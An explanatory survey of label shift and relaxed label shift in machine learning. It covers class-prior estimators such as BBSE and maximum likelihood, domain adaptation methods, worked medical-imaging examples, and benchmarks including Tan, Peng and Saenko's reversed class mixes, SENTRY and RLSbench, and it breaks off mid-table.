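# Benchmarks of relaxed label shift, where class priors and class-conditional distributions change together

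## Label shift, relaxed label shift and how class priors are estimated

A hospital trains a classifier to detect a disease on X-rays, and a second hospital then uses it. The second hospital sees fewer patients with the disease and has a different scanner. Either change can make the classifier less accurate and alter the share of patients it flags. When only the disease rate changes, well-studied methods estimate the new rate from the classifier's outputs, without any new diagnoses, and adjust the predictions to match. Relaxed label shift is the harder case, in which the disease rate and the appearance of the images change together. Researchers have built several benchmarks (collections of datasets with a fixed way of scoring methods) to test which methods still work in this case.

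Something close to this happened in London in the winter of 2023–24. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that ran Google's mammography system alongside human readers at 12 screening sites, without letting it affect any patient's care. The team had set the system's decision threshold on images from about 2016. In the first weeks, the system would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. Equipment was probably part of the reason. In the team's older data, the recall rate was 10.9% on a newer Hologic machine and 6.3% on an older model from the same manufacturer. Cancer was also more common among the women screened later in the trial than among those screened at the start. A hospital cannot work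 out from the recall rate alone how much of a rise comes from more cancer and how much from a new machine.

### Label shift

The source data are the labelled examples used to train a classifier, and the target data are the unlabelled examples it later classifies. Here x is an input, such as an X-ray, and y is its class, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". The class prior p(y) is the share of each class in a population, usually called prevalence when there are two classes. The class-conditional distribution p(x|y) is the distribution of inputs within one class, such as X-rays of patients with pneumonia. The subscripts s and t mark source and target.

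Under label shift, the target class priors p_t(y) differ from the source priors p_s(y), but the class-conditional distributions stay the same, so p_t(x|y) = p_s(x|y) for every class. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a pneumonia classifier trained in August on data in which 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January it flags 5% of the week's patients. This is label shift if pneumonia has become more common but looks the same on an X-ray as it did in summer.

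The label shift assumption fits problems in which the class causes the input, as diseases cause symptoms. The best-known alternative is covariate shift, where the inputs change but p(y|x), the chance of each class given the input, stays fixed. Covariate shift would be a bad assumption in a pneumonia epidemic, when a patient with a cough is much more likely than usual to have pneumonia. Some assumption is necessary because, as Lipton and colleagues point out, if anything may change between source and target, unlabelled data is not enough to determine what did.

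The vocabulary varies between fields. In *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023) write that "prior probability shift", "target shift" and "class-prior change" all refer to label shift. They classify types of dataset shift and test prevalence estimators under them. Their field calls the estimation of class priors "quantification". They concede that an unchanging p(x|y) is "difficult to fulfil or verify" in practice.

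### Relaxed label shift

Changes in disease prevalence, the standard example of label shift, often break the label shift assumption. *RLSbench* (Garg, Erickson and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for relaxed label shift, notes that the share of positive cases rose and fell during the COVID-19 epidemic while treatment protocols, the ages of the infected and the virus itself were also changing. As a result, the positive cases in one month differed in character from those in another.

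They therefore let the class priors change in any way at all and put a limit on how far each class-conditional distribution may move:

max over y of D(p_s(x|y), p_t(x|y)) ≤ ε

Here D measures the distance between two distributions and ε is a small positive number. The maximum means that the limit applies to the class that has changed most. One choice for D is the Wasserstein-infinity distance, which requires that the source distribution of each class can be turned into the target distribution without moving any point further than ε. D could also measure the distance between the features that a network extracts from the images, instead of between the images themselves.

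The definition is precise, but nobody checks whether datasets satisfy it. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that for small ε these distances are hard to verify with a finite number of samples, and that they have no rigorous account of the sense in which the shifts in popular datasets satisfy the bound. In practice, "limited" means a change of the kind found between existing datasets, such as ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and ImageNetV2, a later attempt to collect a similar set. A benchmark result is therefore evidence about the pairs of datasets tested and others like them, but not about every problem where the shift is below some known ε.

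*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) lists several pairs of medical source and target datasets where scanner, prevalence and population all differ. One is a pair of chest X-ray collections, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. Another uses three sets of retinal photographs, with EyePACS as the source and Messidor and APTOS as the targets.

### Estimating the class priors

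The simplest prior estimator, the raw count, is the share of the classifier's predictions on the target data that fall in each class. A variant averages the predicted probabilities instead. The classifier's bias carries over to both estimates. If it produces more false positives than false negatives for a class, the raw count overestimates that class's prior.

Confusion-matrix estimators correct the raw count with error rates measured on source data. Lipton and colleagues derive theirs, black box shift estimation (BBSE), in a few steps. The classifier's prediction ŷ depends on the input and on nothing else. If the inputs of each class have the same distribution in source and target, then so do the predictions for each class, and the error rates carry over:

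p_t(ŷ|y) = p_s(ŷ|y)

This is the only place where the derivation uses the label-shift assumption, and everything after it depends on it. The share of target cases predicted as class i is then a sum over the true classes j:

p_t(ŷ = i) = Σ_j p_s(ŷ = i | y = j) · p_t(y = j)

Everything in this equation is measurable except the target priors. Let w_j = p_t(y = j) / p_s(y = j) be the ratio of target to source prior for class j. Let μ be the list of predicted shares on the target data, and let C be the confusion matrix, whose entry C_ij is the share of source examples that the classifier puts in class i and that really belong to class j. The equations become

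C w = μ, and so w = C⁻¹ μ

Multiplying each weight by the source prior of its class gives the target prior. Every class in the target must also occur in the source, and C must be invertible, which it is not if the classifier cannot tell some classes apart. The classifier does not have to be accurate or unbiased, but a weak one makes the estimate noisier.

With two classes the whole procedure shrinks to one line, which González and colleagues give under the name "adjusted classify and count":

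estimated prevalence = (raw count − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

A forerunner of the idea appeared in epidemiology in 1966, before machine learning researchers took it up. Lipton and colleagues learned of it after submitting their paper.

Matrix inversion can be unstable when data are scarce. In *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts*, Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues (2019) proposed a more stable version, RLLS. It chooses weights that make Cw close to μ but penalizes weights far from 1, the value they would all have if the priors had not changed. In their experiments on the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10, RLLS improved accuracy over earlier methods, especially with few samples and large shifts.

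Maximum-likelihood estimators use the full predicted probabilities and look for the priors under which the target data would be most probable. The usual algorithm, which Saerens and colleagues published in 2002, goes by the names SLD and MLLS. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, set it out as a loop:

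1. Start with the source priors as a guess at the target priors.
2. Adjust the predicted probabilities of every target case to the current guess.
3. Average the adjusted probabilities over all target cases, and take the averages as the new guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops moving.

The likelihood is provably concave, so the loop cannot get stuck at an inferior local peak. The derivation also assumes fixed class-conditional distributions, because it replaces the unknown p_t(x|y) in the likelihood of a target case with p_s(x|y).

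Unlike BBSE, this method relies on calibrated probabilities, meaning that 80% of the cases scored 0.80 for a disease should have it. Modern neural networks are often poorly calibrated. When Alexandari and colleagues first recalibrated the classifier on held-out source data, with a separate correction for each class, maximum likelihood outperformed both BBSE and RLLS across their datasets. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) attributes this advantage to information lost in BBSE, which is roughly equivalent to maximum likelihood with a particular, coarse form of calibration.

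None of this theory covers a change in p(x|y), and newer estimators also tend to assume that p(x|y) stays fixed. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026), for example, assumes that p_t(x|y) and p_s(x|y) are equal.

### Reweighting the classifier

An estimate of the target priors is useful in its own right, for instance to an epidemiologist who only wants to know how common a disease is. It can also correct individual predictions. Reweighting multiplies each predicted probability by the weight of its class and rescales the results so that they sum to 1:

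p_t(y = j | x) = w_j · p_s(y = j | x) / Σ_k w_k · p_s(y = k | x)

Step 2 of the maximum-likelihood loop applies this formula. If the classifier was trained on equal numbers of examples from every class, the source priors are all the same, and multiplying by the target priors is enough. Reweighting needs no retraining. Lipton and colleagues instead retrained the classifier, counting each source example w times.

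### Methods that adapt to new inputs

Estimators and reweighting address changes in the class priors. Domain adaptation, a separate line of research, has mostly addressed changes in p(x|y). The benchmarks combine the two, and most of their adaptation methods belong to three families. The usual baseline is the source-only classifier, which is trained on source data and applied to the target without adaptation.

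Domain-adversarial training uses two networks. The first turns inputs into features and classifies them. The second is trained to predict from the features whether an example came from the source or the target, while the first is also trained to make that prediction fail. The second network takes only the features as input in DANN, but takes the features combined with the predicted class probabilities in CDANN.

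Self-training treats the model's own predictions on target data as true labels. PseudoLabel trains on the predictions that pass a confidence threshold. FixMatch takes the predicted label for a lightly altered copy of an image and trains the model to predict the same label for a heavily altered copy. Noisy Student labels all the target data, trains a new model on the source and target data together, and repeats.

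Test-time adaptation adjusts a small part of a trained model on unlabelled target data. BN-adapt recomputes the means and standard deviations that the network's batch-normalisation layers use to rescale their inputs. TENT also tunes the parameters of those layers to make the predictions more confident.

All of these methods learn from target data whose mix of classes may differ from the source's, which can mislead them. Suppose 30% of source patients and 10% of target patients are ill. Domain-adversarial training can then match the two overall feature distributions only by giving some healthy target patients the features of ill source patients. One remedy is pseudo-balanced resampling, which draws target examples during training so that the predicted classes are equally frequent. It relies on predictions because the true classes are unknown.

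### A worked example

Suppose a test for one disease is evaluated on source data where the prevalence is 30%. Its sensitivity (the share of ill patients it flags) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears) are both 0.90, so its false positive rate is 0.10. At the new hospital the true prevalence is 10%, but nobody there knows this.

Suppose first that the error rates hold. The test correctly flags 0.90 × 10% = 9% of patients and wrongly flags 0.10 × 90% = 9%, so 18% test positive, nearly double the true rate of 10%. The correction gives (0.18 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.10, which matches the true rate exactly.

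Now suppose the hospital's new scanner produces images on which the test has sensitivity 0.70 and specificity 0.95. The test flags 7% of patients correctly and 4.5% wrongly, so 11.5% test positive. The hospital has no labels from the new scanner, so it puts the old error rates into the formula and estimates the prevalence as (0.115 − 0.10) / 0.80 ≈ 0.019.

| | Old error rates hold | New scanner |
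|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Specificity | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| True prevalence | 10% | 10% |
| Raw count | 18% | 11.5% |
| Corrected estimate | 10% | 1.9% |

The corrected estimate is off by about 8 percentage points, and the raw count by 1.5. The raw count is close by luck, because the missed cases and false alarms almost cancel out. The corrected estimate is further off because it subtracts false positives at the old rate of 10%, while the new scanner produces half as many.

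Maximum likelihood has the same problem. If the classifier outputs only "positive" or "negative", with probabilities calibrated on the source data, the loop starts at 30%, moves to 13.2% and then 8.1%, and settles at the same 1.9%. If the change were slightly larger, with a specificity of 0.97 instead of 0.95, 9.7% of patients would test positive and the formula would return a negative prevalence. The usual fix in BBSE is to set negative weights to zero, but reweighting would then give every patient a zero chance of being ill.

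In these calculations the whole difference between source and target counts as a change in prevalence. One can instead assume that prevalence has stayed roughly the same. It then makes sense to correct for a new scanner by mapping its scores onto the distribution of scores from the old one, as Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) do in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*. The method worked well on their mammograms, and on one unseen scanner it raised sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 from 0.295 to 0.651. But in the example, 34% of patients in the source data test positive, and the mapping would bring the positive rate at the new hospital back to about 34%, when only 10% of its patients are ill. Roschewitz and colleagues warn against using the method automatically when the cause of a shift is unclear.

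The error in the prior carries over to individual patients. Suppose the classifier gives a patient a score of 0.80. With the wrong prevalence of 1.9%, the weight for illness is 0.019 / 0.30, or about 0.06, and the weight for health is 0.981 / 0.70, or about 1.40. Reweighting lowers the score to about 0.15. With the true prevalence of 10%, the score would be 0.51. A doctor who follows up every patient above 0.50 would therefore not follow up this one because of the bad estimate.

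Knowing the true prevalence would not fully repair the predictions either, because the reweighting formula adjusts only how common each class is and assumes that the class-conditional distributions of scores stay fixed. On source data, 79% of patients who test positive are ill. Reweighting with the true prevalence of 10% lowers that figure to 50%, which would be correct on the old scanner. On the new scanner, the correct figure is 61%, because 7 of every 11.5 positive results are true positives.

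## Tan, Peng and Saenko's 2020 benchmark: image styles with reversed class mixes

In the worked example, a new scanner and a lower disease rate together made the prior correction inaccurate. Tan, Peng and Saenko (2019), in *Class-imbalanced Domain Adaptation*, tested the same kind of combined change on real images. They presented the work at a computer vision workshop in 2020 and describe it as the first benchmark of its kind for deep learning.

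The suite has 22 tasks. In each, a classifier learns from labelled images in one style and then classifies unlabelled images in another. Four tasks use digits, which are handwritten (MNIST and USPS), photographed on houses (SVHN) or computer-generated. Six use Office-Home, a collection of 65 kinds of everyday object shown in photographs, clip art and product pictures. The other twelve use 40 common classes from DomainNet, a much larger collection, shown in photographs, clip art, paintings and sketches.

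### Reversing the class mix

The datasets already differed in style, so Tan and colleagues only had to create a difference in class priors. For the digits and Office-Home, they discarded images until the class sizes followed a Pareto distribution, in which a few classes are common and many are rare. The order of the classes from most to least common is reversed between source and target. They ranked the digits by value and the objects alphabetically, so 0 is the most common digit in the target and the rarest in the source. Later papers call this protocol RS-UT, for "reversely-unbalanced source, unbalanced target". Tan and colleagues kept DomainNet's natural class mix, which already varies between styles, though less severely.

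The reversal is a harsh test because the classifier is trained on the fewest examples of the classes that are most common in the test data. Each dataset also has only one reversed mix, so the same classes are always the most common, and a method's score could depend on which classes those are.

The change of style is also large. A source-only classifier trained on Office-Home photographs scores 35.51% on clip art. Nobody has measured how far the class-conditional distributions moved, but the shift may be too large to call "limited".

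### Ten existing methods

Tan and colleagues tested ten existing methods and one of their own, COAL. Of the ten, only BBSE, the confusion-matrix estimator, corrects just the class priors. Five others make source and target features similar overall, FDANN does this less strictly, and the remaining three were designed for cases where some classes are missing from one side. The scores below are accuracies computed for each class and then averaged, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

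| Method | What it adjusts | Digits | Office-Home | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | nothing | 74.81 | 51.55 | 62.52 |
| BBSE | class priors | 72.14 | 44.33 | 55.25 |
| DAN | features | 75.20 | 51.95* | 67.07 |
| JAN | features | 70.86 | 55.72 | 72.48 |
| DANN | features | 75.98 | 56.85 | 74.46 |
| MCD | features | 73.10 | 44.93 | 65.42 |
| BSP | features | 72.41 | 40.24 | 74.09 |
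| FDANN | features, loosely | 70.48 | 53.88 | 69.52 |
| PADA | features, classes may be missing | 72.86 | 42.66 | 64.48 |
| ETN | features, classes may be missing | 66.84 | 55.43* | 73.99 |
| UAN | features, classes may be missing | 65.10 | 54.68* | 72.05 |
| COAL | features and class mix | 84.33 | 58.87 | 75.89 |

\* Recomputed from the six task scores; the printed averages are 45.02 for DAN, 52.14 for ETN and 48.62 for UAN.

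The recomputed figures change one of the paper's main findings. Tan and colleagues write that 7 of the 10 methods did worse than no adaptation on Office-Home. By their printed averages, 6 did worse. By averages recomputed from the paper's task scores, 4 did (BBSE, MCD, BSP and PADA). DAN moves from well below the source-only classifier to just above it.

On the digits, where the averages are sound, 8 of the 10 methods fell below the source-only baseline. On DomainNet, which has a milder natural shift, only BBSE did.

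The harm from matching features has a theoretical explanation, which Tan and colleagues take from a theorem by Zhao and colleagues (2019):

source error + target error ≥ ½ (d(class mixes) − d(features))²

Here d(class mixes) is the distance between the source and target class priors, and d(features) is the distance between the two feature distributions. If training makes the feature distributions identical, d(features) is zero and the two errors must add up to at least half the square of d(class mixes). This minimum rises as the class mixes get further apart.

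The experiments fit this. DAN, JAN, DANN and FDANN all did better when the weight on feature matching was 5 to 10 times lower than the default. The table uses these lower weights, and Tan and colleagues report that many methods did much worse with the defaults. On one task, USPS to MNIST, they also varied the shift in steps from balanced classes to the full reversal, keeping the number of images constant. Over that range, MCD, which trains two classifiers and tunes the features until the two agree on the target, fell from 91.45 to 77.18, and COAL fell from 93.42 to 88.12.

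### Why BBSE did badly

BBSE scored below the source-only classifier on all 22 tasks. The digit results are weak evidence that it hurts performance, because most of the loss comes from MNIST to USPS, where BBSE scored 78.84, with a spread of 10.73, against 87.92 for source-only. On the other three digit tasks it lost about half a point on average. On Office-Home and DomainNet it lost about 7 points, and the losses were distributed across all 18 tasks.

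An obvious explanation is that the error rates measured on source photographs do not hold for clip art. The reversed class mix probably makes the problem worse, because BBSE retrains the classifier with extra weight on classes that are more common in the target, and those classes have the fewest source images. A few images therefore have a large influence on the result.

The choice of metric also puts BBSE at a disadvantage, even if its estimates are perfect. A classifier gets the most predictions right overall by picking the class with the highest p_t(y) · p_t(x|y), which favours common classes, whereas it gets the highest per-class mean accuracy by picking the class with the highest p_t(x|y), regardless of how common each class is.

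Suppose a disease test returns a single number. In each group, results follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on −1 for healthy patients and +1 for ill patients. 90% of patients are healthy, but a classifier trained on balanced data puts the cut-off at 0. Reweighting with the true priors moves it to 1.10.

| | Balanced classifier | Reweighted with the true priors |
|---|---|---|
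| Healthy patients classified correctly | 84% | 98% |
| Ill patients classified correctly | 84% | 46% |
| Overall accuracy | 84% | 93% |
| Per-class mean accuracy | 84% | 72% |

The correction is exactly right and makes the classifier more accurate overall, but it lowers its score on the benchmark's metric by 12 points. The source-only classifier in the main results was also trained on equal numbers of examples from each class, so it was already suited to this metric.

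Tan and colleagues had a good reason to use per-class accuracy: when a few classes dominate the target, a classifier can have high overall accuracy while failing on all the others. But per-class accuracy does not reward matching the target class mix, which is what BBSE is for.

The paper reports neither overall accuracy nor the priors that BBSE estimated, so it is hard to say how much of the loss is due to the metric. The DomainNet results suggest that bad estimates caused much of it. DomainNet's class mixes differ less than Office-Home's, so accurate weights should have caused a smaller loss there, but the loss was just as big.

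### COAL and source balancing

COAL is designed to match source and target features class by class while learning the target's class mix. Its classifier stores one vector for each class, called a prototype, and scores an image by how similar its features are to each prototype. Training on the unlabelled target images moves the prototypes to make predictions less certain, which draws the prototypes towards the target images' features. It also changes the feature network to make predictions more certain, which gathers each target image's features around the nearest prototype.

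The second part is self-training. On each pass, COAL labels all the target images with its own predictions and trains on the most confident ones in each predicted class. It starts with the top 5% and adds 5 percentage points per pass, up to 30% (the digit tasks use other values). Selecting within each class keeps the easy classes from crowding out the rest. Because COAL takes the same percentage of every predicted class, the selected images have the same class proportions as its predictions. COAL doesn't correct these proportions using source error rates, and relies on the predictions improving as the source and target features align.

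Both parts helped. On eight tasks chosen at random, COAL averaged 77.44. Without self-training it averaged 72.23, and without the prototype alignment 74.98.

COAL also draws equal numbers of source images from each class, a step that made a large difference to other methods. On USPS to MNIST, this source balancing raised DANN from 42.77 to 77.28 and MCD from 20.15 to 77.18, but COAL only from 87.50 to 88.12. Tan and colleagues count improvements in 20 of 25 comparisons, but their figures show 19, with one tie and five losses. Three of the losses were MCD's, on the Office-Home and DomainNet tasks. The main results for the other methods already include source balancing, so COAL's lead does not come from this step.

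Part of COAL's lead may come from tuning. Tan and colleagues tuned the competing methods on a single DomainNet task, paintings to clip art, and used the resulting settings on every task. COAL had its own self-training settings for the digits, with separate ones for SVHN to MNIST. Its lead over DANN was largest on the digits, at 8.4 points. On Office-Home and DomainNet, where COAL used one set of values, the lead was 2.0 and 1.4 points.

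### SENTRY

Self-training can reinforce a model's errors. If the model confidently mistakes a clip-art kettle for a mug, training on that label makes it more confident. In *SENTRY*, Prabhu, Khare and colleagues (2020) try to catch these errors before training on them.

For each target image, SENTRY makes three randomly altered copies and classifies them. If at least two of the three predictions match the original's, SENTRY treats the image as reliable and trains the model to be more confident about one of the matching copies. Otherwise, it trains the model to be less confident about one of the copies whose prediction differed. SENTRY also balances the source classes, applies pseudo-balanced resampling to the target, and adds a loss term that encourages the model to spread its recent predictions evenly over the classes.

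SENTRY averaged 65.25 on the reversed Office-Home tasks. The next best method, which samples the same classes from source and target in each training batch, averaged 61.67. On DomainNet, SENTRY scored 81.39 and COAL scored 75.89.

The reliability check accounts for most of this. SENTRY scored 56.8 when adapting from photographs to clip art. When Prabhu and colleagues made the model more confident about every target image, the score dropped to 44.9, about the same as with no adaptation. When they used the true labels to decide which predictions to trust, the score was 80.1, so a better check could improve the results a lot.

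Pseudo-balanced resampling added at most about half a point on that task. The gain rose to 3.7 points when Tan, Peng and Saenko removed the term that encourages evenly spread predictions, which suggests that resampling and this term have largely the same effect.

Prabhu and colleagues also ran a more controlled test, from SVHN to versions of MNIST with increasingly uneven class sizes. They kept the number of target training images constant and tested on the ordinary MNIST test set. When the largest class was 100 times the size of the smallest, SENTRY scored 85.6, down from 92.9 with balanced classes. COAL fell from 78.8 to 70.0. InstaPBM, another self-training method, dropped from 90.7 to 65.9, below the source-only classifier's 68.1.

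Scores from different papers should be compared with care. The source-only classifier of Prabhu and colleagues scores 54.39 on reversed Office-Home, nearly 3 points more than the one in the original benchmark, and they copied most of the competing scores from earlier papers. DAN, JAN and FDANN all score below this higher baseline, so they would count as harmful. Some of the gap between the baselines comes from cropping. Models are usually tested on only the centre of each image, which cuts off parts of objects in clip art because they tend to fill the frame. With centre-cropping, Prabhu and colleagues' source-only score falls to 53.30 and SENTRY's to 63.86. RLSbench later tested SENTRY and other methods under common conditions.

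### Later work

Later papers applied the protocol to other datasets and kinds of method. *Domain Adaptation with Adversarial Training on Penultimate Activations* (2022) uses reversed Office-Home to test an adversarial method, and *Label Shift Adapter for Test-Time Adaptation under Covariate and Label Shifts* (2023) uses it for test-time adaptation. *Imbalanced Open Set Domain Adaptation via Moving-threshold Estimation and Gradual Alignment* (2023) includes a reversed version of VisDA-C, whose source images are computer renderings and whose target images are real. In the reversed version, the largest class is 10, 50 or 100 times the size of the smallest.

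Sun, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Conditional Alignment based on Label Shift Calibration for Imbalanced Domain Adaptation*, combine class-by-class feature alignment with calibration for label shift. They acknowledge that self-training has given promising results when style and class mix both change, but note that a classifier trained on the source has a different decision bias from the target. The combination is sensible to try because BBSE, which corrects priors without alignment, scored 13 points below source-only training on clip art to product pictures in the original benchmark.

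*Prototypical Distillation and Debiased Tuning for Black-box Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Liang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) tests on reversed Office-Home in a stricter setting, where the source model is available only through an online service that returns a label and a confidence. A confusion-matrix estimator is hard to use here because it needs labelled source data. The paper's method trains a new model on the service's outputs, then fine-tunes it on its own confident predictions. During fine-tuning, it uses the raw count as an estimate of the class priors to keep the common classes from dominating.

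More recent work has also tried larger pretrained models in related settings. *Rethinking the Backbone in Class Imbalanced Federated Source Free Domain Adaptation* (2025) uses the same three Office-Home styles with uneven classes, but splits the target data among three clients and evaluates on balanced data. *Label Shift Aware Adaptation for Online Zero-shot Learning with Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training* (2026) returns to estimating class priors and reweighting, using CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. It assumes that CLIP's training data is varied enough to cover the target images, leaving the class mix as the main thing to correct.

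## RLSbench: how it was built and how adaptation methods did without correction

Tan, Peng and Saenko's benchmark had one reversed class mix per dataset and scored methods by per-class accuracy. RLSbench, which Garg and colleagues presented in July 2023, draws many class mixes at random and scores methods by overall accuracy on the target. It is also much larger, with 560 combinations of source, target and class mix across images, text and tables. Garg and colleagues trained over 30,000 models, or about 54 per combination.

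RLSbench makes two criticisms of earlier work. First, most academic datasets, such as the satellite image collection FMoW, have little or no shift in class priors between source and target, so researchers had developed methods that implicitly assume a fixed class mix. Second, papers could not be compared because they used different datasets and metrics, some left out the simple prior corrections as baselines, and some used labelled target data to choose between models.

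### What changes besides the class priors

RLSbench uses 14 existing datasets, which Garg and colleagues arranged into 56 source-target pairs. Eleven of the datasets are images, one is text and two are tabular.

| Dataset | Inputs | What differs between source and target |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, CIFAR100 | small photographs | image quality, through artificial corruption |
| Entity13, Entity30, Living17, Nonliving26 | ImageNet photographs | the subtypes in each class, such as breeds of dog |
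| Camelyon | microscope slides of lymph nodes | hospital |
| FMoW | satellite images | year and region |
| Office-Home, DomainNet | objects | style, such as photograph or sketch |
| VisDA | objects | computer rendering or real image |
| CivilComments | online comments | the articles people commented on |
| MIMIC readmissions | hospital records | year |
| Retiring Adults | US census survey records | the population surveyed |

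Some of these shifts are close to those that occur when a classifier is used in practice. In Camelyon, the task is to find tumour tissue in slides from hospitals that stain and scan them differently. In the MIMIC pairs, a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital is trained on one year's records and applied to another's. The change from photographs to sketches is much larger, and few people would need a classifier to handle it without any labelled sketches. The suite therefore mixes small and large changes in the class-conditional distributions, with no common scale for comparing them.

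### Simulating a change in the priors

The datasets have little prior shift of their own, so Garg and colleagues add it by resampling the target to fit a new class mix, leaving the source unchanged. Resampling changes how many examples of each class the target contains but not what the examples within a class look like, so any difference in p(x|y) between source and target comes from the original data.

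They draw each new mix from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of generating random shares that add up to 1:

new priors ~ Dirichlet(α·π₁, α·π₂, …, α·π_K)

Here π₁ to π_K are the target's original priors and α sets the severity. On average the new priors equal the original ones, but individual draws differ more from them as α gets smaller. The benchmark uses α = 10, 3, 1 and 0.5, plus a fifth level, "None", that keeps the original priors. With 56 pairs, five severity levels and two random seeds, there are 560 settings, 112 at each level.

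A useful measure of how uneven a mix is is the sum of the squared priors, which is the chance that two randomly chosen target examples belong to the same class. If S is this sum for the original mix, its expected value after the draw is

(1 + α·S) / (1 + α)

For ten equally common classes, S = 10 × 0.1² = 0.10. At α = 0.5, the expected value of S is (1 + 0.05) / 1.5 = 0.70, about the same as for a target with two classes split 82% to 18%. The table also shows how often a single class makes up more than half of the target.

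| α | Each Dirichlet parameter | Expected sum of squared priors | Chance that one class exceeds 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.10 | 0% |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.18 | 2% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.33 | 34% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 77% |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 91% |

Even α = 10 produces a substantial shift, with the most common of the ten classes averaging a 29% share and the rarest 1%.

These figures follow the formula as printed. If the software also multiplied α by the number of classes, which is an easy variation to make in code, each of the ten parameters would equal α. At α = 0.5, the expected sum would then be 0.25 instead of 0.70, and one class would exceed half of the target only 15% of the time.

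The Office-Home results fit the printed formula better. At severe shift they include scores such as 83.3, 87.5 and 100, which look like 5 of 6, 7 of 8 and all images classified correctly. Very small test sets would produce such scores, and a dominant class can make a test set very small. If a class has 12 test images and must make up 70% of the target, the whole test set can have only about 17 images, assuming the simulation only discards images and never repeats any. In a set of eight images, one image changes the score by 12.5 points, so each severe Office-Home result is weak evidence on its own.

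A dominant class also makes the results noisier on large datasets. Suppose a source-only classifier recognises 90% of target dogs and 50% of target wolves. Its accuracy is close to 90% if nearly all of the target is dogs and close to 50% if nearly all of it is wolves, although the classifier and the images are the same. Two draws per pair are too few to average this out. Comparisons between methods are less affected because the methods are tested on the same draws, and the averages over all 112 settings at a severity level are more reliable than the score on any one pair.

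This design is easier than the reversed mixes in one respect. The source keeps its usual mix, so a class that dominates the target is normally no rarer in the training data than any other. A method is then less likely to fail because it had too few examples to learn a class, so any failure is more likely to come from the change in priors.

### Pairs where only the priors change

In 13 of the 56 pairs, one for every dataset except Retiring Adults, the target is held-out data from the source. Source and target therefore have the same distribution until a prior shift is added. That shift changes only the class proportions and not the distribution within each class, so these pairs test ordinary rather than relaxed label shift.

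| What differs | Settings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 26 | 5% |
| Class priors only | 104 | 19% |
| Class-conditional distributions, with or without added prior shift | 430 | 77% |

The held-out pairs are a useful control, because a method that lowers accuracy on them does harm where the inputs haven't changed. But they also distort the averages. Methods that adapt to new inputs have nothing to gain on these pairs, so the averages understate their gains on the others. If a method gained 4 points on each of the 43 pairs with changed inputs and lost 1 point on each of the 13 without, its average gain would be 2.8 points. The averages flatter prior correction, because error rates measured on source data still hold on the held-out pairs. Including these pairs therefore makes confusion-matrix estimators look more dependable under relaxed label shift than they are.

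### The methods and their settings

Garg and colleagues' code lists 13 methods, two of which are versions of source-only training. One uses the training images as they are, and the other uses augmentation, meaning that it also trains on randomly altered copies of them. The remaining 11 are adaptation methods:

- DANN and CDANN, which use domain-adversarial training, and two weighted versions of them, IW-DANN and IW-CDANN.
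- PseudoLabel, FixMatch, Noisy Student and SENTRY, which use self-training.
- BN-adapt, TENT and CORAL, which adjust a model that has already been trained. CORAL matches the correlations between features in the source and the target.

Only some of the adaptation methods apply to every kind of data. FixMatch, for example, depends on altering an image without changing its class, and there is no obvious equivalent for a row of hospital records. For text and tabular data, PseudoLabel is the only self-training method in the comparison.

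Every method needs settings, such as a learning rate, and a rule for when to stop training. Researchers usually choose both by checking accuracy on held-out labelled data, but in domain adaptation the target data has no labels. Garg and colleagues therefore use held-out source data. They choose the general training settings that work best for the source-only classifier and keep them for the other methods. Within each training run, they keep the version of the model that scores best on this held-out data.

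RLSbench also tested choosing the stopping point by source accuracy, which requires no target labels, instead of by target accuracy. This lowered the final score by about 2 points on image datasets and 8 on tabular datasets, and the gap grew as the prior shift became more severe. A likely reason is that held-out source data has the source's class mix. If one class makes up 80% of the target but only 10% of the source, a model can get much worse at recognising that class while its source accuracy falls only slightly.

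Eight points is a lot on these tables, where the averages of all the methods, with and without correction, lie roughly between 60% and 72%, so the stopping rule can matter as much as the choice of method. On images, 2 points is nearly CDANN's average lead over source-only training. A researcher who used target labels to stop a new method, but not its baseline, could report a gain of that size even if the new method had no effect.

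### Accuracy without correction

Before Garg and colleagues added pseudo-balanced resampling or reweighting, most of the adaptation methods beat the source-only classifier when there was little or no added prior shift. Their advantage shrank as the shift grew, and at α = 0.5 they did worse than the source-only classifier, except for Noisy Student on images.

The averages over all five severity levels look better than this:

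| Method | Average accuracy on images | Difference from source-only |
|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 68.94 | – |
| SENTRY | 66.14 | −2.80 |
| CDANN | 71.40 | +2.46 |
| FixMatch | 73.37 | +4.43 |

FixMatch and CDANN gained enough at the milder levels of shift to stay ahead on average. This table is a poor guide for choosing a method when a severe change in the class mix is expected, because Noisy Student, which held up best at α = 0.5, ranks below DANN, CDANN and FixMatch on the overall average.

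A change in priors alone can make BN-adapt fail. The method recentres each feature on its target average, assuming that a different average means a different kind of image. Suppose a feature averages −1 for healthy patients and +1 for ill ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each group, and half of the source patients are ill. The source average is 0, which is also the best cut-off, and 97.7% of patients are classified correctly. If only 10% of target patients are ill and the scanner is the same, the target average is −0.8. Recentring then moves the cut-off to −0.8, close to the middle of the healthy group.

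| | Source-only | BN-adapt |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off on the original scale | 0 | −0.8 |
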